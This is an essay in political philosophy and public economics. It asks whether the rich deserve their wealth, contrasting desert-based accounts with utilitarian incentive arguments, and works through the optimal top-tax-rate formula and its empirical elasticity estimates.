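# Do the rich deserve their wealth? Desert and utilitarian justifications of inequality

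## What it means to say that someone deserves something

"The rich deserve their wealth" is a claim about the justice of economic inequality, and it often comes up in arguments about taxes, inheritance and executive pay. Two people can accept it and mean quite different things. One thinks that large rewards encourage people to create products and firms that benefit everybody, and would give up the claim if the rewards stopped having that effect. The other thinks that someone who has built something valuable ought to have the proceeds, even if paying her benefits nobody else. They may agree about most policies and disagree only about a tax that takes a great deal from the rich without discouraging any of them from productive work.

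Philosophers use the word *desert* to mean that a person merits some treatment because of something about them, usually something they have done, whether or not any rule grants it. Aristotle held that just shares are proportional, so that, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, someone twice as deserving ought to get twice as much. John Stuart Mill wrote in the nineteenth century that everyone considers it just for people to get what they deserve, though *Notes to Desert* (Feldman and Skow, 2020) points out that he was reporting common opinion, not endorsing it. Later political philosophers mostly did not base their theories of justice on desert. John Rawls's theory, which dominated the late twentieth century, did not rely on it, and neither did the defense of private holdings by Robert Nozick, his best-known libertarian critic. *On Being Deserving* (McLeod,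 1995) found that a few books and a dozen articles made up nearly all the philosophical writing on the subject.

Four invented people make the differences easier to see. A founder starts a company that sells a $100 product to a million willing buyers, and she becomes very rich. An heir receives an equally large fortune from a parent and has done nothing to earn it. A lottery winner bought one ticket in a lawful lottery and won a similar sum. A nurse works night shifts on a hospital ward, does the job well, and owns a car and some modest savings. The nurse is relevant because any account on which the founder deserves her millions also implies something about what the nurse deserves.

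### The parts of a desert claim

A complete desert claim has the form "S deserves M in virtue of B", where S is a person, M is a treatment, and B, the *desert base*, is a fact about the person that makes the treatment fitting. In the standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert*, a student deserves a high grade from her teacher because she did excellent work in the course.

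The claim "The founder deserves her fortune" omits the desert base, and anyone who makes the claim must be able to say what she deserves the fortune for. The base might be her years of work, the product's value to buyers, or the savings she risked. People often agree that someone deserves something without agreeing on the base. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal, and needs money because of illness in the family. Everyone may think the employee deserves a raise, but their reasons may differ.

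The student's grade also comes from somebody, and philosophers disagree about whether "from whom" is a separate part of the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* (2002) sets out the case that it is not, since someone who has had a run of misfortune may deserve better luck without deserving it from anyone, and where there is a source, it can be included in the thing deserved ("praise from his teacher"). The question matters for wealth. Perhaps the founder deserves $100 from each buyer, but the buyers have already paid. To oppose a tax on desert grounds, she needs a claim against the state that it leave the money with her, and it isn't obvious that the first claim implies the second.

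The modern discussion starts from "Justice and Personal Desert", an essay by the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg, first published in 1963. Feinberg gave examples that hardly anyone would dispute. A student deserves a good grade for a good paper, an athlete deserves a prize for excelling in a competition, and a researcher who perfects a serum against a disease deserves gratitude. Criminals deserve the contempt of their community, the victim of an industrial accident deserves compensation from a negligent employer, and a diligent official deserves promotion. In each case, Feinberg saw "a certain sort of propriety" (quoted in Babcock) in the person's being treated that way. He thought nothing more could be said in general, because what makes a person deserving depends on the treatment in question.

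Whether someone can deserve a fortune therefore depends on what sort of treatment a fortune is. Feinberg denied that income is a prize or a reward, and held that people can deserve it only as compensation for burdens. Garbage collectors, in his view, deserve extra pay because the work is unpleasant and they had few other options. If he is right, the nurse who works nights has a better claim than most rich people do, and desert by itself would make everyone's overall benefits equal. Feinberg did not conclude that incomes should be equal, because he thought desert was only one consideration among several. Those who think the founder deserves her millions have to reject his premise and find a basis for desert that supports unequal benefits.

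### What can serve as a base

The least disputed condition on a desert base is that it must be a fact about the person. Nobody deserves anything because three is a prime number, for example. But this condition excludes very little, since holding the winning ticket is a fact about a lottery winner, and being his mother's son is a fact about an heir.

Many writers therefore add that A deserves x in virtue of y (the base) only if A is responsible for y. Ordinary cases support this condition. McLeod mentions a cashier who hands over the money at gunpoint and deserves no blame for the loss, and a student whose roommate wrote her term paper and who deserves no credit for it. The condition would rule out the heir's claim to deserve his wealth. It would rule out the lottery winner's claim almost as clearly, since he is responsible for buying the ticket but not for its number coming up.

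The main counterexample to the view that desert requires responsibility comes from Fred Feldman. A restaurant negligently serves spoiled food and its customers fall ill. They deserve compensation on the basis of the harm they suffered, though they bear no responsibility for it. Saul Smilansky, defending the link with responsibility, replied that people who fall below some baseline through no fault of their own can deserve help for that reason, so responsibility still matters. Others say that justice requires compensating such victims but that, strictly speaking, they do not *deserve* it.

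This does little for the heir or the lottery winner, because the customers deserve compensation for a loss and neither of these two has lost anything. They need a case in which someone deserves a gain on a base for which that person is not responsible. Abad (2011), in *Desert, Responsibility and Luck Egalitarianism*, gives the example of a beauty contest, in which the most beautiful contestant deserves first prize. One could answer that the prize goes to her under the rules of the contest, and that without the contest nobody would owe her money for her looks. But Abad's main point is that refuting a claim of this kind takes a moral argument, and the definition of "deserve" is not enough. We understand what someone means by saying that a man deserves good things because of his noble birth, though the claim may be false. The same is true of the claim that an heir deserves an inheritance.

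Most writers also hold that the base must already exist when the person begins to deserve something. On this view, someone deserves an apology for an insult only after it has been given. Feldman objects that a soldier who volunteers for a dangerous mission may deserve honour before setting out. That seems to me a weaker case than the restaurant, because the soldier has already volunteered, and volunteering is a good base for deserving honour.

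David Schmidtz, a libertarian philosopher, argues that people can come to deserve their talents and opportunities afterwards, by what they do with them, so it is often too soon to tell whether someone deserves a head start. Young (2017) replies in *Wage Desert and the Success of Organisations* that a decision to give someone a chance must rest on some reason that exists at the time. If Schmidtz's idea extends to money, an heir who uses a fortune well may come to deserve having received it. On the usual view, using it well earns him gratitude and perhaps admiration, but does not strengthen his claim to the original sum.

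### Desert and entitlement

An *entitlement* is a claim that a person has because the rules of an institution grant it. Some authors call this "institutional desert", which invites confusion. A person can be entitled to something without deserving it, as a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. A wealthy grandfather has two grandchildren. One is rich and vicious and has never treated him with respect; the other is poor and has always been respectful and caring. He leaves everything to the vicious one, who is clearly entitled to the fortune by law, but it is hard to find anything about him that makes him deserve it. Even if kindness to a grandfather doesn't make the other grandchild deserve a fortune either, the vicious grandchild's case is enough to distinguish entitlement from desert.

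People can also deserve things that no rule grants them. An athlete who trains for years, at real sacrifice, deserves her chance to compete even if the organisers cancel the competition at the last minute and no rule promised it to her. McLeod goes further and imagines a world without institutions, in which Abel builds a shelter and hunts his own food until idle Cain kills him and takes it all. It seems true that Abel deserved his possessions and that Cain does not, though no rules make it true. People also don't always deserve what the rules in force assign to them. If they did, strong and healthy slaves would have deserved to work in the fields without pay.

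Wages also show the difference between entitlement and desert. Young imagines a hospital orderly whose contract guarantees the salary of the head of neurosurgery. The orderly is entitled to the full salary, but few people would call it deserved. The nurse's contract, by contrast, may entitle her to less than she deserves. Crocker (2018) says in *The Desert of the Rich* that heirs do not deserve their inheritance, no matter how much their parents deserved the wealth, although the heirs may well be entitled to it. People can transfer entitlements to others under the right conditions, but on this view they cannot transfer desert.

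### How much a desert claim settles

Feinberg wrote that a person's desert of something is always a reason for giving it to them, "but not always a conclusive reason". Philosophers call this a *pro tanto* reason, meaning one that has weight but can be outweighed by other reasons. The fastest runner in a race may deserve to win but fall injured near the line, and the trophy should still go to whoever crosses first. Similarly, showing that a founder deserves her fortune isn't enough to show that taxing it is wrong, because other considerations, such as other people's needs, may weigh more. And even if an heir doesn't deserve his fortune, it may still be wrong to take it from him, because he may be entitled to it.

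Some desert is *comparative*, meaning it concerns how one person fares relative to others. Suppose that two nurses do equally good work and each deserves $80,000 a year, but the hospital pays one $80,000 and the other $100,000. The first nurse gets exactly what she deserves when considered alone, but she can still complain that her colleague gets more for equally good work. A defender of the founder's wealth may therefore need to show both that the founder deserves a fortune and that she deserves a thousand times what the nurse has.

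How desert bears on what we ought to do depends on one's moral theory. *Consequentialism* is the view that the rightness of acts or rules depends only on how good their outcomes are. *Utilitarianism* is the form of consequentialism that measures outcomes by total well-being. A utilitarian therefore judges the founder's fortune by whether another arrangement would produce more total well-being, and her past work matters only as evidence about those effects. *Non-consequentialists* deny that rightness depends only on outcomes. They may hold, for instance, that we should keep a promise even when breaking it would do slightly more good, and some hold that we have a duty to give people what they deserve. A consequentialist who is not a utilitarian can also count people getting what they deserve as one of the things that make an outcome good.

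### Income, wealth and rent

*Income* is what a person receives over a period, such as a year's salary or dividends. *Wealth* is what a person owns at a given moment, minus debts. The nurse has a steady income and little wealth. The founder may have drawn a small salary for years while her shares in the company grew to be worth many millions, and the heir could be rich without ever having earned money. Most philosophical discussions of economic desert are about wages, and their conclusions do not automatically apply to wealth. If the nurse deserves this year's pay, she has a good claim to the part of it she saves. She may or may not also deserve thirty years of investment returns on those savings, and for large fortunes the returns are often the more important issue.

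*Economic rent*, which is not specific to landlords, is the part of a payment above what was needed to get the service supplied. If the founder would have started the company for $5 million and it has brought her $60 million, $55 million of that is rent. If the nurse earns $80,000 and would have stayed in the job for $75,000, her rent is $5,000 a year. The definition does not imply that rent is undeserved, since a devoted nurse who would do the same work for half her pay does not deserve only half.

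### Three readings of the sentence

On the *incentive reading*, "X deserves the reward" means that rewarding X is useful because it encourages more services like X's. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described the utilitarian interpretation of desert this way. On the *entitlement reading*, "X deserves the wealth" means that X got it under valid or fair rules. On the *desert reading*, it means that it is fitting for X to have the wealth because of what X did or is, regardless of rules and future benefits.

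*The ‘Deserving’ Rich?*, a paper on social policy, classifies the arguments differently. It distinguishes arguments from merit, effort and risk, from incentives for wealth creation, and from the character and behaviour of the rich. The arguments from merit and from character both belong to the desert reading, but they base desert on different things. The list omits the entitlement reading, which best fits the heir.

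Each of the three readings can be true of a person when the other two are false. If a mediocre surgeon threatens to leave during a staff shortage, the hospital may pay her a bonus that no contract requires. The bonus is useful, but she neither deserves it nor has a right to it. The lottery winner is entitled to his prize, but he did nothing that merits millions and nothing that anyone needs to encourage. The nurse may deserve a raise that her contract does not provide and that would not change how she works. The founder is harder to judge because all three readings may be true of her, and people can easily mistake evidence for one reading for evidence for the others.

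## The incentive reading: "deserve" as "it is useful to reward"

The best-known statement of the incentive reading is a footnote in Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics*. On this view, to say that a man deserves a reward is to say that "it is expedient to reward him", so that he and others will expect similar rewards for similar services. His past service gives him a claim to the reward only because it shows people what sort of conduct brings rewards.

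Sidgwick thought a determinist could still use "deserve" to mean "it is useful to reward". Determinists hold that every choice is the necessary result of earlier causes. Sidgwick thought that merit and responsibility, in their ordinary senses, assume free will, so if determinism is true, a thief is not responsible for his theft in the ordinary sense. But a determinist has as much reason as anyone to want fewer thefts. She can call the thief responsible and mean that it is right to punish him, mainly so that the fear of punishment will stop him and others from stealing in future. Likewise, she can say that someone deserves a reward for doing something useful and mean that it is useful to reward him, mainly so that the hope of reward will encourage him and others to do similar things in future.

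Sidgwick took no side on free will in his ethics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that he meant to defend this interpretation himself. But he thought that choosing between this interpretation and the ordinary notion made almost no practical difference, because nobody can tell how much of an achievement came from free choice and how much from talent and upbringing. Someone who believes in free will therefore has to settle for rewarding voluntary services according to their worth, and must then find out what they are worth.

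Sidgwick rejected market prices as a measure, partly because a monopolist can raise them by supplying less. He then considered a panel of enlightened judges who would pay all workers according to the intrinsic value of their labour. The judges would have to compare necessities with luxuries, which people may enjoy more but could not enjoy at all without the necessities. They would also have to compare the scientist who discovers a principle with the inventor who applies it. Sidgwick saw no way to make such comparisons. He proposed asking instead what reward will get people to provide the service, and whether the rest of society gains more from the service than the reward costs.

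A hospital manager can use that question even though she can't tell what a night of nursing is intrinsically worth compared with a heart operation. She can see that the hospital is short of nurses when it pays $70,000 a year and fully staffed when it pays $80,000, and she can form some idea of whether patients gain more than the extra pay costs.

Difficulty in measuring desert doesn't change what the word means. If a court can't find out who committed a burglary, it doesn't conclude that "guilty" means "useful to convict". The political theorist David Miller, in *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, complains that Sidgwick moved too quickly between asking whether desert is a coherent idea and asking whether any economy could reward it accurately. Sidgwick presented his new question as what remains once we give up an ideally just order as impracticable, which suggests that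 he still thought there was such an ideal.

### Mill on effort and skill

John Stuart Mill had reached the same practical conclusion without relying on determinism. In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he imagined a cooperative workshop and asked whether its more skilled members should get higher pay. One party says no, because anyone who does their best deserves as much as anyone else, and talented people already enjoy admiration and influence. The other party says that the skilled worker produces more, so a larger share of the joint product is really hers. If she gets only an equal share, this party argues, the others can fairly ask her to produce only as much as they do, which would take her less time. Mill thought that neither party could refute the other, that "any choice between them, on grounds of justice, must be perfectly arbitrary", and that only social utility could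 decide.

Miller thinks Mill gave up too soon on reconciling effort and contribution as grounds for desert. Effort makes people deserving when it is sensibly directed at producing something valuable, and talent produces nothing until someone has worked to develop and use it. The two grounds therefore overlap a good deal, and the parties disagree only about whether to discount the part of a contribution that comes purely from natural talent. We also don't have to choose between the grounds. A school can give one prize to the best pupil and another to the one who tried hardest, or it can weigh the two together. Some ways of combining them are bad. Thomas Hurka has suggested multiplying effort by contribution (D = E × C), and Miller objects that a producer could then become more deserving by switching to a more laborious way of making the same thing. But Mill gave no argument that every weighting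 is arbitrary.

Even if Mill is right about the workshop, his argument covers only cases where the two grounds conflict. If one nurse works harder than another and also does more for the patients, both grounds favour paying her more, so there is no conflict to settle by appealing to utility. Using utility to break a tie is also different from making it the meaning of "deserve". A committee that finds two scientists equally deserving of a grant may give it to the one who will use it better, without thinking that this made her deserving.

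### Smart and Arneson

In the twentieth century the philosopher J. J. C. Smart developed Sidgwick's idea into a general account of praise and blame. Jefferson (2019), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, quotes Smart's comparison of two schoolboys who neglect their homework. One is too stupid for threats or promises to make any difference, while the other is lazy and will work if the schoolmaster threatens him. Smart held that this difference justifies holding only the lazy boy responsible, even if heredity and environment fully determine what both boys do.

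Smart also distinguished blaming people from grading them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares grading someone to judging that one apple is better than another, which does not imply that the person is responsible for being good or bad. On this view, one can rate the founder as a superb organiser without deciding whether she deserves anything for it.

Smart put most weight on a distinction he took from Sidgwick, between the usefulness of an action and the usefulness of praising it. In his part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), he describes a sailor honouring a captured enemy submarine commander for his skill. The skill did a lot of harm, but the sailor is right to honour it because men on his own side will then aspire to similar skill. Conversely, if a scientist would have made a discovery without a prize, and the prize would encourage nobody else, then rewarding the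 discovery is useless, however useful the discovery may be.

Richard Arneson revised Smart's account in *The Smart Theory of Moral Responsibility and Desert* (2003). *Consequentializing Moral Responsibility* (Klampfer 2014) quotes his formulation, in which people are fit objects of reward or punishment for an act if they are "influenceable", meaning that rewarding or punishing them for it would improve the future by changing how likely they are to act that way again. Sidgwick's version also counts the effects on other people. If a rich founder has retired and will never start another company, no reward can influence what she does in business. On Sidgwick's version, she may still deserve one if seeing it would influence younger founders.

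### Where usefulness and desert come apart

Miller points out that we sometimes feel bound to reward a deed that nobody can repeat. Suppose the keeper of a lighthouse rows out in a storm the night before it closes for good and saves a ship's crew. A utilitarian can say that other people will hear of his reward and be braver in their own emergencies, or that he expects something and will be hurt to get nothing. But he still seems to deserve a reward even if the shipowner would pay him privately and he expects nothing. Miller also notes that Sidgwick can't appeal to the keeper's expectations anyway, because Sidgwick treated satisfying expectations and rewarding desert as separate parts of justice.

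The incentive reading also implies that someone can deserve more because she likes her job less. The nurse earns $80,000 but would stay for $75,000. Suppose an equally good colleague would quit if paid less than $80,000. The hospital then has an incentive reason to pay the last $5,000 to the colleague but not to the nurse. Sidgwick himself thought it strange to reward a man less "because he is zealous and eager" in his work. He was criticising market bargaining, but his point applies equally to asking what reward will get someone to provide a service.

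In a later chapter, Sidgwick defended this feature of the utilitarian scale of rewards. He thought common sense already takes account of how hard it is to get people to act, since we see little merit in things people tend to do too much of anyway. Miller answers that this may be true of moral praise, which we reserve for acts like heroic rescues, but it isn't true of pay. We don't think people with a vocation should earn less. And we think firefighters should get something for the risks they run, such as extra time off, even if they would all stay in the job without it.

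A utilitarian can reply that managers don't know who would work for less, and that if they tried to find out, nurses would learn to hide their devotion. Paying everyone the same is then the useful policy. This is probably right, and it explains why the incentive reading rarely leads to strange results in practice. But if a manager had an easy and secret way to discover the lowest salary each nurse would accept, the incentive reading would imply that the devoted nurse no longer deserved her last $5,000, although nothing about her work had changed.

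It can also be useful to reward people who deserve nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who threatens to kill a dozen hostages unless he gets half an hour of prime-time television. Giving him the airtime may be the best thing to do, but he doesn't deserve it. Sidgwick's wording arguably excludes this case, because releasing people you have kidnapped is neither a service to society nor something we want to encourage. The mediocre surgeon's bonus is a better counterexample, because she provides a real service and the patients may gain more from it than the bonus costs. Her claim to deserve the money looks even weaker if a better surgeon gets no bonus because he never thought of threatening to leave.

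The best-known counterexample, from the philosopher E. F. Carritt, concerns punishment. A very cruel crime has become common in a town, and the police can't catch any of the criminals. They might deter others by hanging an innocent man whom everyone believes to be guilty. Sidgwick's account of punishment applies only to people who have done something harmful, so it doesn't imply that this man deserves to hang. But it is hard to explain why a utilitarian should want that restriction. If the purpose of punishment is to influence behaviour, and a false belief in the man's guilt would influence it as well as a true one, then his innocence can matter only indirectly.

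The same thing can happen with wealth. A ministry that wants more young people to study engineering might secretly hire an actor to pose as the inventor of a new battery and publicly pay him a fortune. If nobody finds out, this may attract more students than rewarding the real inventor, who is shy and comes across badly on television, even though the actor would deserve none of the money.

### A substitute for desert

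In Miller's view, Sidgwick replaced a backward-looking idea with a forward-looking one. Whether the lighthouse keeper deserves a reward depends on what he did in the storm, while the usefulness of rewarding him depends on what happens afterwards. A deserved reward is often useful too, because rewarding good work tends to produce more of it, but it need not be. Sidgwick recognized this difference when he wrote, in reviewing common-sense morality, that the ordinary notion of merit concerns only the past, not the bad effects of leaving merit unrewarded. It is fairer to read him as offering determinists a substitute for desert than as reporting what most people mean by it.

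Counterexamples are less of a problem for the incentive reading if it is meant to replace the ordinary idea of desert. Smart accepted that utilitarianism sometimes conflicts with common-sense ethics, and thought this counted against common sense. He argued that a principle based on general benevolence is more secure than our feelings about particular cases, which may be left over from traditional and uncritical thinking. Klampfer, who defends a consequentialist account of responsibility, cites experiments in which people's judgements about responsibility varied with things that should not matter, such as whether they were judging a close friend or a stranger. He concludes that a philosophical account does not have to fit those judgements. Miller admits that his argument will not trouble a thoroughgoing consequentialist. The argument is more of a problem for Sidgwick, who wrote that people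 are likely to reject a philosopher's method if its results conflict flagrantly with common opinion.

If "the founder deserves her fortune" just means that it is useful to let her have it, then her deserving it can't be a further reason to let her have it. A defender of her fortune has to show that the reward is useful before saying that she deserves it. If a smaller reward would have been just as useful, the defender has to agree that she didn't deserve the rest.

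### What the most useful institution would grant

Many consequentialists would respond to the counterexamples by evaluating general rules instead of single rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such view, on which a person deserves something for having a certain feature if the rules of an ideal institution, which doesn't have to exist, would grant it to people with that feature. An institution is ideal if it would produce more utility than any alternative. Defining "ideal" as "gives people what they deserve" would make the account circular.

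This handles several of the cases. A practice of rewarding rescuers encourages rescues, even if rewarding the keeper encourages nobody. A rule that gave airtime to kidnappers would produce more kidnappers. A practice of hanging innocent people would need officials with the power to deceive everyone, and citizens would fear the courts if they suspected it.

Jefferson argues that the practice of blame as a whole must have good effects, but each use of it need not. People who take part in the practice don't have to think about its effects. They can look back at what someone did and resent it or feel grateful for it, and the practice may work better if they do. This seems to be the best reply to Miller's diagnosis, because it explains why people base everyday judgements of desert on past actions, even though the practice of making those judgements is justified by its future effects.

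Nurses remain a problem for the incentive reading. Miller points out that a rule designed to encourage work has to take account of whether people would do the work anyway, and that this applies to whole occupations as well as to individuals. If most nurses would work for the love of it and most tax lawyers would not, the most useful pay scale would give nurses less for that reason. The earlier reply about hidden preferences is weaker here, because anyone can count the applicants for each job.

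The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of Nancy, who wins a figure-skating competition under reasonable rules. The most useful rules would have differed slightly, requiring, among other things, a seven-minute free programme and a team uniform. Nancy didn't meet those requirements, so the account implies that she can't justify her claim to deserve the medal. A consequentialist could add that the best rules include one requiring people to honour any reasonable rules already in force. That would justify giving Nancy the medal, but it would make her desert hard to distinguish from entitlement.

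A more serious objection is that the most useful institution might be unfair. Suppose that total well-being would be highest if a small minority did all the dangerous work for low pay. On the incentive reading, members of the minority would then deserve that burden, even in a society that had never adopted the scheme. The natural reply is that unfair schemes cause too much resentment to ever be the most useful. Jefferson similarly argues that blaming people who aren't responsible would not, in practice, improve everyone else's behaviour. These replies may well be correct, but whether the minority deserve their burden would then depend on how much resentment it causes, and that seems to be the wrong basis for desert.

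The account also has odd results for people who got rich without doing anything. Miller, discussing Rawls, observes that allowing inheritance may be useful because it encourages people to save. If so, the ideal-institution account implies that heirs *deserve* what they inherit, because the best rules would give the fortune to whoever the will names. It also implies that lottery winners deserve their jackpots if a state lottery is the best way to pay for hospitals. The prospect of enriching a child can give a parent a reason to save, but the child can deserve the money only because of something about the child.

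### Incentive income and deserved income

The philosopher Julian Lamont distinguishes incentive income from deserved income. We can take incentive income to be the payment needed to get someone to do the work, and deserved income to be the payment that fits what they did. The nurse's incentive income is $75,000. Her deserved income depends on the desert base, which might be her effort, her contribution to the patients' health or the hardship of working nights. It could be $90,000, or it could also be $75,000. For the surgeon who threatens to leave, incentive income is probably higher than deserved income.

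The gap can be much larger for a fortune. Of the founder's $60 million, $55 million is rent. On the incentive reading, she deserves the other $5 million, plus whatever part of the rent is needed to attract future founders, who can't know in advance whether they will succeed. If she deserves more, it must be on some other basis. Anyone who defends her fortune on incentives alone therefore needs evidence about how people respond to rewards and taxes, to establish how much of the $60 million affects what she and other founders do.

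## How much inequality the utilitarian argument supports

The utilitarian argument about inequality starts with a case for equality. People usually spend money on their most urgent needs first, so an extra $1,000 does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*. If a fixed sum is divided among people who all benefit from money in the same way, equal shares produce the most total well-being, because under any other division, moving some money from a richer person to a poorer one would increase total well-being.

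The economist Francis Edgeworth drew this conclusion in 1897. Mankiw (2010) explains in *Spreading the Wealth Around* that a utilitarian planner with full information would tax away everything people earn because of above-average ability and use it to bring everyone else up to the average.

A common way to quantify this idea is to treat utility as the logarithm of income. Each doubling of income then adds the same amount of utility, whether from $20,000 to $40,000 or from $1 million to $2 million, and an extra dollar adds fifty times as much utility for someone with $20,000 as for someone with $1 million. Suppose the government takes $1,000 from the richer person. His utility falls by ln(1,000,000/999,000), or about 0.001. Giving the poorer person only $20 raises her utility by about the same amount, ln(20,020/20,000). The transfer therefore raises total utility unless about 98% or more of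 the money is lost along the way.

The exact figure depends on the assumption that utility is the logarithm of income. If it were the square root, the transfer would stop being worthwhile once about 86% disappeared. Mankiw, a Harvard economist who rejects the utilitarian approach, objects that there is no scientific way to compare the utility two people get from a dollar. He adds in *Defending the One Percent* (2013) that some people choose highly paid careers because they care more about money than others do, which would give a utilitarian a reason to let them have more of it. That is a fair point about a banker and an economics professor, but to cancel out a fiftyfold difference in income under logarithmic utility, the millionaire would have to be fifty times better than the poorer person at turning money into well-being.

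### Why a utilitarian stops short of equality

The main reason not to equalise incomes is that there would be less to share. In a 1975 book, the economist Arthur Okun compared redistribution to carrying money from the rich to the poor in a leaky bucket. Some of the money is lost on the way, partly because people who keep less of what they earn may work less. Okun thought we should redistribute despite the leak, but stop before everyone had the same. If utility is the logarithm of income, a utilitarian can accept less leakage the closer two people's incomes are. Moving $1,000 from someone with $60,000 to someone with $40,000 is worthwhile only if less than about a third of it leaks out.

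James Mirrlees built the standard model of the problem in 1971. People in it differ only in how much they can produce in an hour. The government would like to tax ability, but it sees only income, which is ability multiplied by effort. Suppose a surgeon can earn $200 an hour and a nurse $40, and both work 2,000 hours a year. The surgeon earns $400,000 and the nurse $80,000. If taxes left the surgeon with hardly more than the nurse, she could cut her hours to 400, and patients would lose 1,600 hours of surgery a year. She would then earn $80,000, and the tax office could not tell her apart from the nurse.

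The government therefore has to let the surgeon keep enough to make full-time work worth her while, even though the money would do more good elsewhere. How much is enough depends on how strongly people respond to pay. If people worked just as hard whatever they took home, a utilitarian government could equalise incomes without reducing total income. The government should redistribute little or nothing if effort responded very strongly to pay.

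### A formula for the top tax rate

For the highest incomes, economists summarise this trade-off in a short formula. Jones (2022), in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas*, traces the basic version to work that Emmanuel Saez published in 2001. With a term added for the well-being of the rich, it is

t = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a·e)

Here t is the share of each extra dollar of top income paid in taxes of all kinds.

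- **g** is the value of an extra dollar to a rich person, compared with the value of a dollar of government revenue. If utility is logarithmic and the revenue goes to people living on $50,000, then g for someone living on $1.2 million is about 0.04. Many calculations round this to zero.
- **a** measures how thin the top tail of the income distribution is. It is the average income of people in the top bracket divided by the amount by which that average exceeds the bracket's threshold. If the bracket starts at $400,000 and people in it earn $1.2 million on average, a is 1.2/0.8, or 1.5, which is about right for the United States. If they earned only $600,000 on average, a would be 3, and there would be much less income above the threshold to tax.
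- **e** is the response of income to the share people keep. If e is 0.25, people who keep 1% more of each extra dollar report 0.25% more income.

The formula comes from asking when a small tax increase stops being worthwhile. Suppose e is 0.25 and the top bracket starts at $400,000, and the average taxpayer in it earns $1.2 million, which is $800,000 above the threshold. Raising the rate from 50% to 51% collects another 1% of that $800,000, or $8,000. But the share she keeps of each extra dollar falls from 50% to 49%, a drop of 2%, so she earns 0.5% less, or $6,000. The government loses about half of that in tax and still gains $5,000. At a rate of 73%, one more point would also collect $8,000, but the share she keeps would fall from 27% to 26%, a drop of almost 4%, and she would earn about $11,000 less. The government would lose about $8,000 in tax and gain nothing.

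In symbols, let m be the average income in the bracket and z the threshold. The best rate is the one at which

(1 − g)(m − z) = e·m·t/(1 − t)

The left side is the money collected by a small increase, less what that money was worth to the rich. The right side is the tax lost because they earn less. Dividing both sides by m − z and solving for t gives the formula. With a at 1.5, it produces these rates:

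| Response of income (e) | Top rate if g = 0 | Top rate if g = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 40% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% |

When g is zero, the formula gives the rate that raises the most revenue. Any higher rate would hurt the rich and leave less money for everyone else, so even someone who cared nothing about the rich would have a reason to oppose it.

These rates still allow a lot of inequality. Suppose the founder received her $60 million as income in a single year. With a 73% tax on everything above $400,000, she would keep a little over $16 million, more than three times the $5 million she would have started the company for. At 40% she would keep about $36 million. The government leaves her this much partly because it can't observe the lowest reward each founder would accept.

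### How strongly the rich respond

Estimates of e have varied widely. *Panel Estimation of Taxable Income Elasticities with Heterogeneity and Endogenous Budget Sets* (2025) lists estimates from −1.3 to 3 in the 1990s, several near 0.5 in the 2000s, and some between 0.6 and 1.4 since then. An e of 3 would give a top rate of 18%.

One of the newest estimates comes from Norway, which cut tax rates on middle and high incomes in 2006. In *Substitution and Income Effects of Labor Income Taxation*, Graber, Håvarstein and colleagues (2026) compared income growth between people whose rates fell and people whose rates didn't, then subtracted the difference between similar groups in earlier years without a reform. The response was below 0.1 at the median income and 0.35 at the 90th percentile. A tax cut makes an extra hour of work pay more, but it also makes people richer, which may lead them to work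 less. The researchers used data on lottery winners to separate these two effects. At the 90th percentile, they estimated a response of about 0.45 to the better pay alone and about 0.3 to both effects together.

With the American value of a, those two figures would give top rates of about 60% and 69%. But Graber and colleagues conclude that cutting the top rate in Norway would raise revenue. The American value of a may not hold in Norway. The estimates also rise steadily with income, so the very rich may respond more than people at the 90th percentile.

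Two studies examine people with higher incomes. De Rosa, Leites and Rueda studied a 2012 reform in Uruguay that changed tax rates within the top 1% of labour incomes, and found a response of 0.77 among people who went on reporting such income. Dufour-Simard, Michaud and Smart (2025), in *Is the Elasticity of Taxable Income Mostly an Income Effect?*, studied increases in top rates in four Canadian provinces. By a conventional method, the response was 0.10 for people earning less than $200,000 and 0.98 for those earning more. But a higher top rate also costs a very rich person more in total, because more of her income is above the threshold. When the researchers used differences in the provinces' thresholds to allow for this, the figure for the higher group fell to 0.59. In a later version of the paper, *Salience and the Elasticity of Taxable Income*, Dufour, Michaud and Smart attribute the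 difference to salience, meaning that people are more likely to notice a tax increase when it costs them more.

Taken at face value, responses between 0.35 and 0.8 imply top tax rates of roughly 45% to 65% in the United States. But these responses are changes in reported income, and people can report less without working less. In Uruguay, most of those who stopped reporting labour income moved it towards the corporate tax base. If a surgeon does this, her patients lose nothing, and the government may recover some of the tax under another heading. The government can also change the law to make such moves harder, which would lower e and raise the best top rate. The incentive argument is strongest where a tax would lead the surgeon to perform fewer operations, which is probably only part of the response.

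### When the rich create ideas

The standard formula treats the founder's lost effort mainly as lost tax revenue. If she works less, she earns less and pays less tax, but nobody else's wages change. Jones argues that this leaves out the most important loss. New ideas account for most economic growth, fairly few people produce them, and everyone can use an idea once it exists. If high taxes discourage those people, everyone's income is lower as a result.

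Governments can subsidise laboratory research directly, but it is hard to see how they could have subsidised Walmart's business methods or the creation of Uber before anyone knew what these would be. In Jones's model, the prospect of a very high income has to motivate this kind of innovation instead.

How much this matters depends mostly on γ, his measure of how strongly output depends on ideas of this kind. In his main example γ is 0.5, so doubling the stock of ideas would raise output by about 41%. He sets the response of effort to the share people keep at 0.2. Raising the top rate from 50% to 75% halves that share and, in the long run, lowers output per person by about 7%. Before anyone changes their behaviour, the tax increase would bring in about 2.5% of national income. If the government gave all of it to the poorer half of the population, their incomes would rise by 5% from the transfer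 and fall by 7% from the lost ideas.

With an effort response of 0.2, the standard formula gives a top tax rate of 77%. When Jones accounts for the effect of taxes on new ideas, he finds that the rate that raises the most revenue is 65%, and the rate that is best for workers is 9%. Workers do better at the lower rate because higher taxes lead to fewer new ideas, which reduces their wages as well as the government's revenue. When he also counts the well-being of the rich, the best rate is 12% or −17% (a subsidy), depending on how much the rich change their effort when taxes make them poorer.

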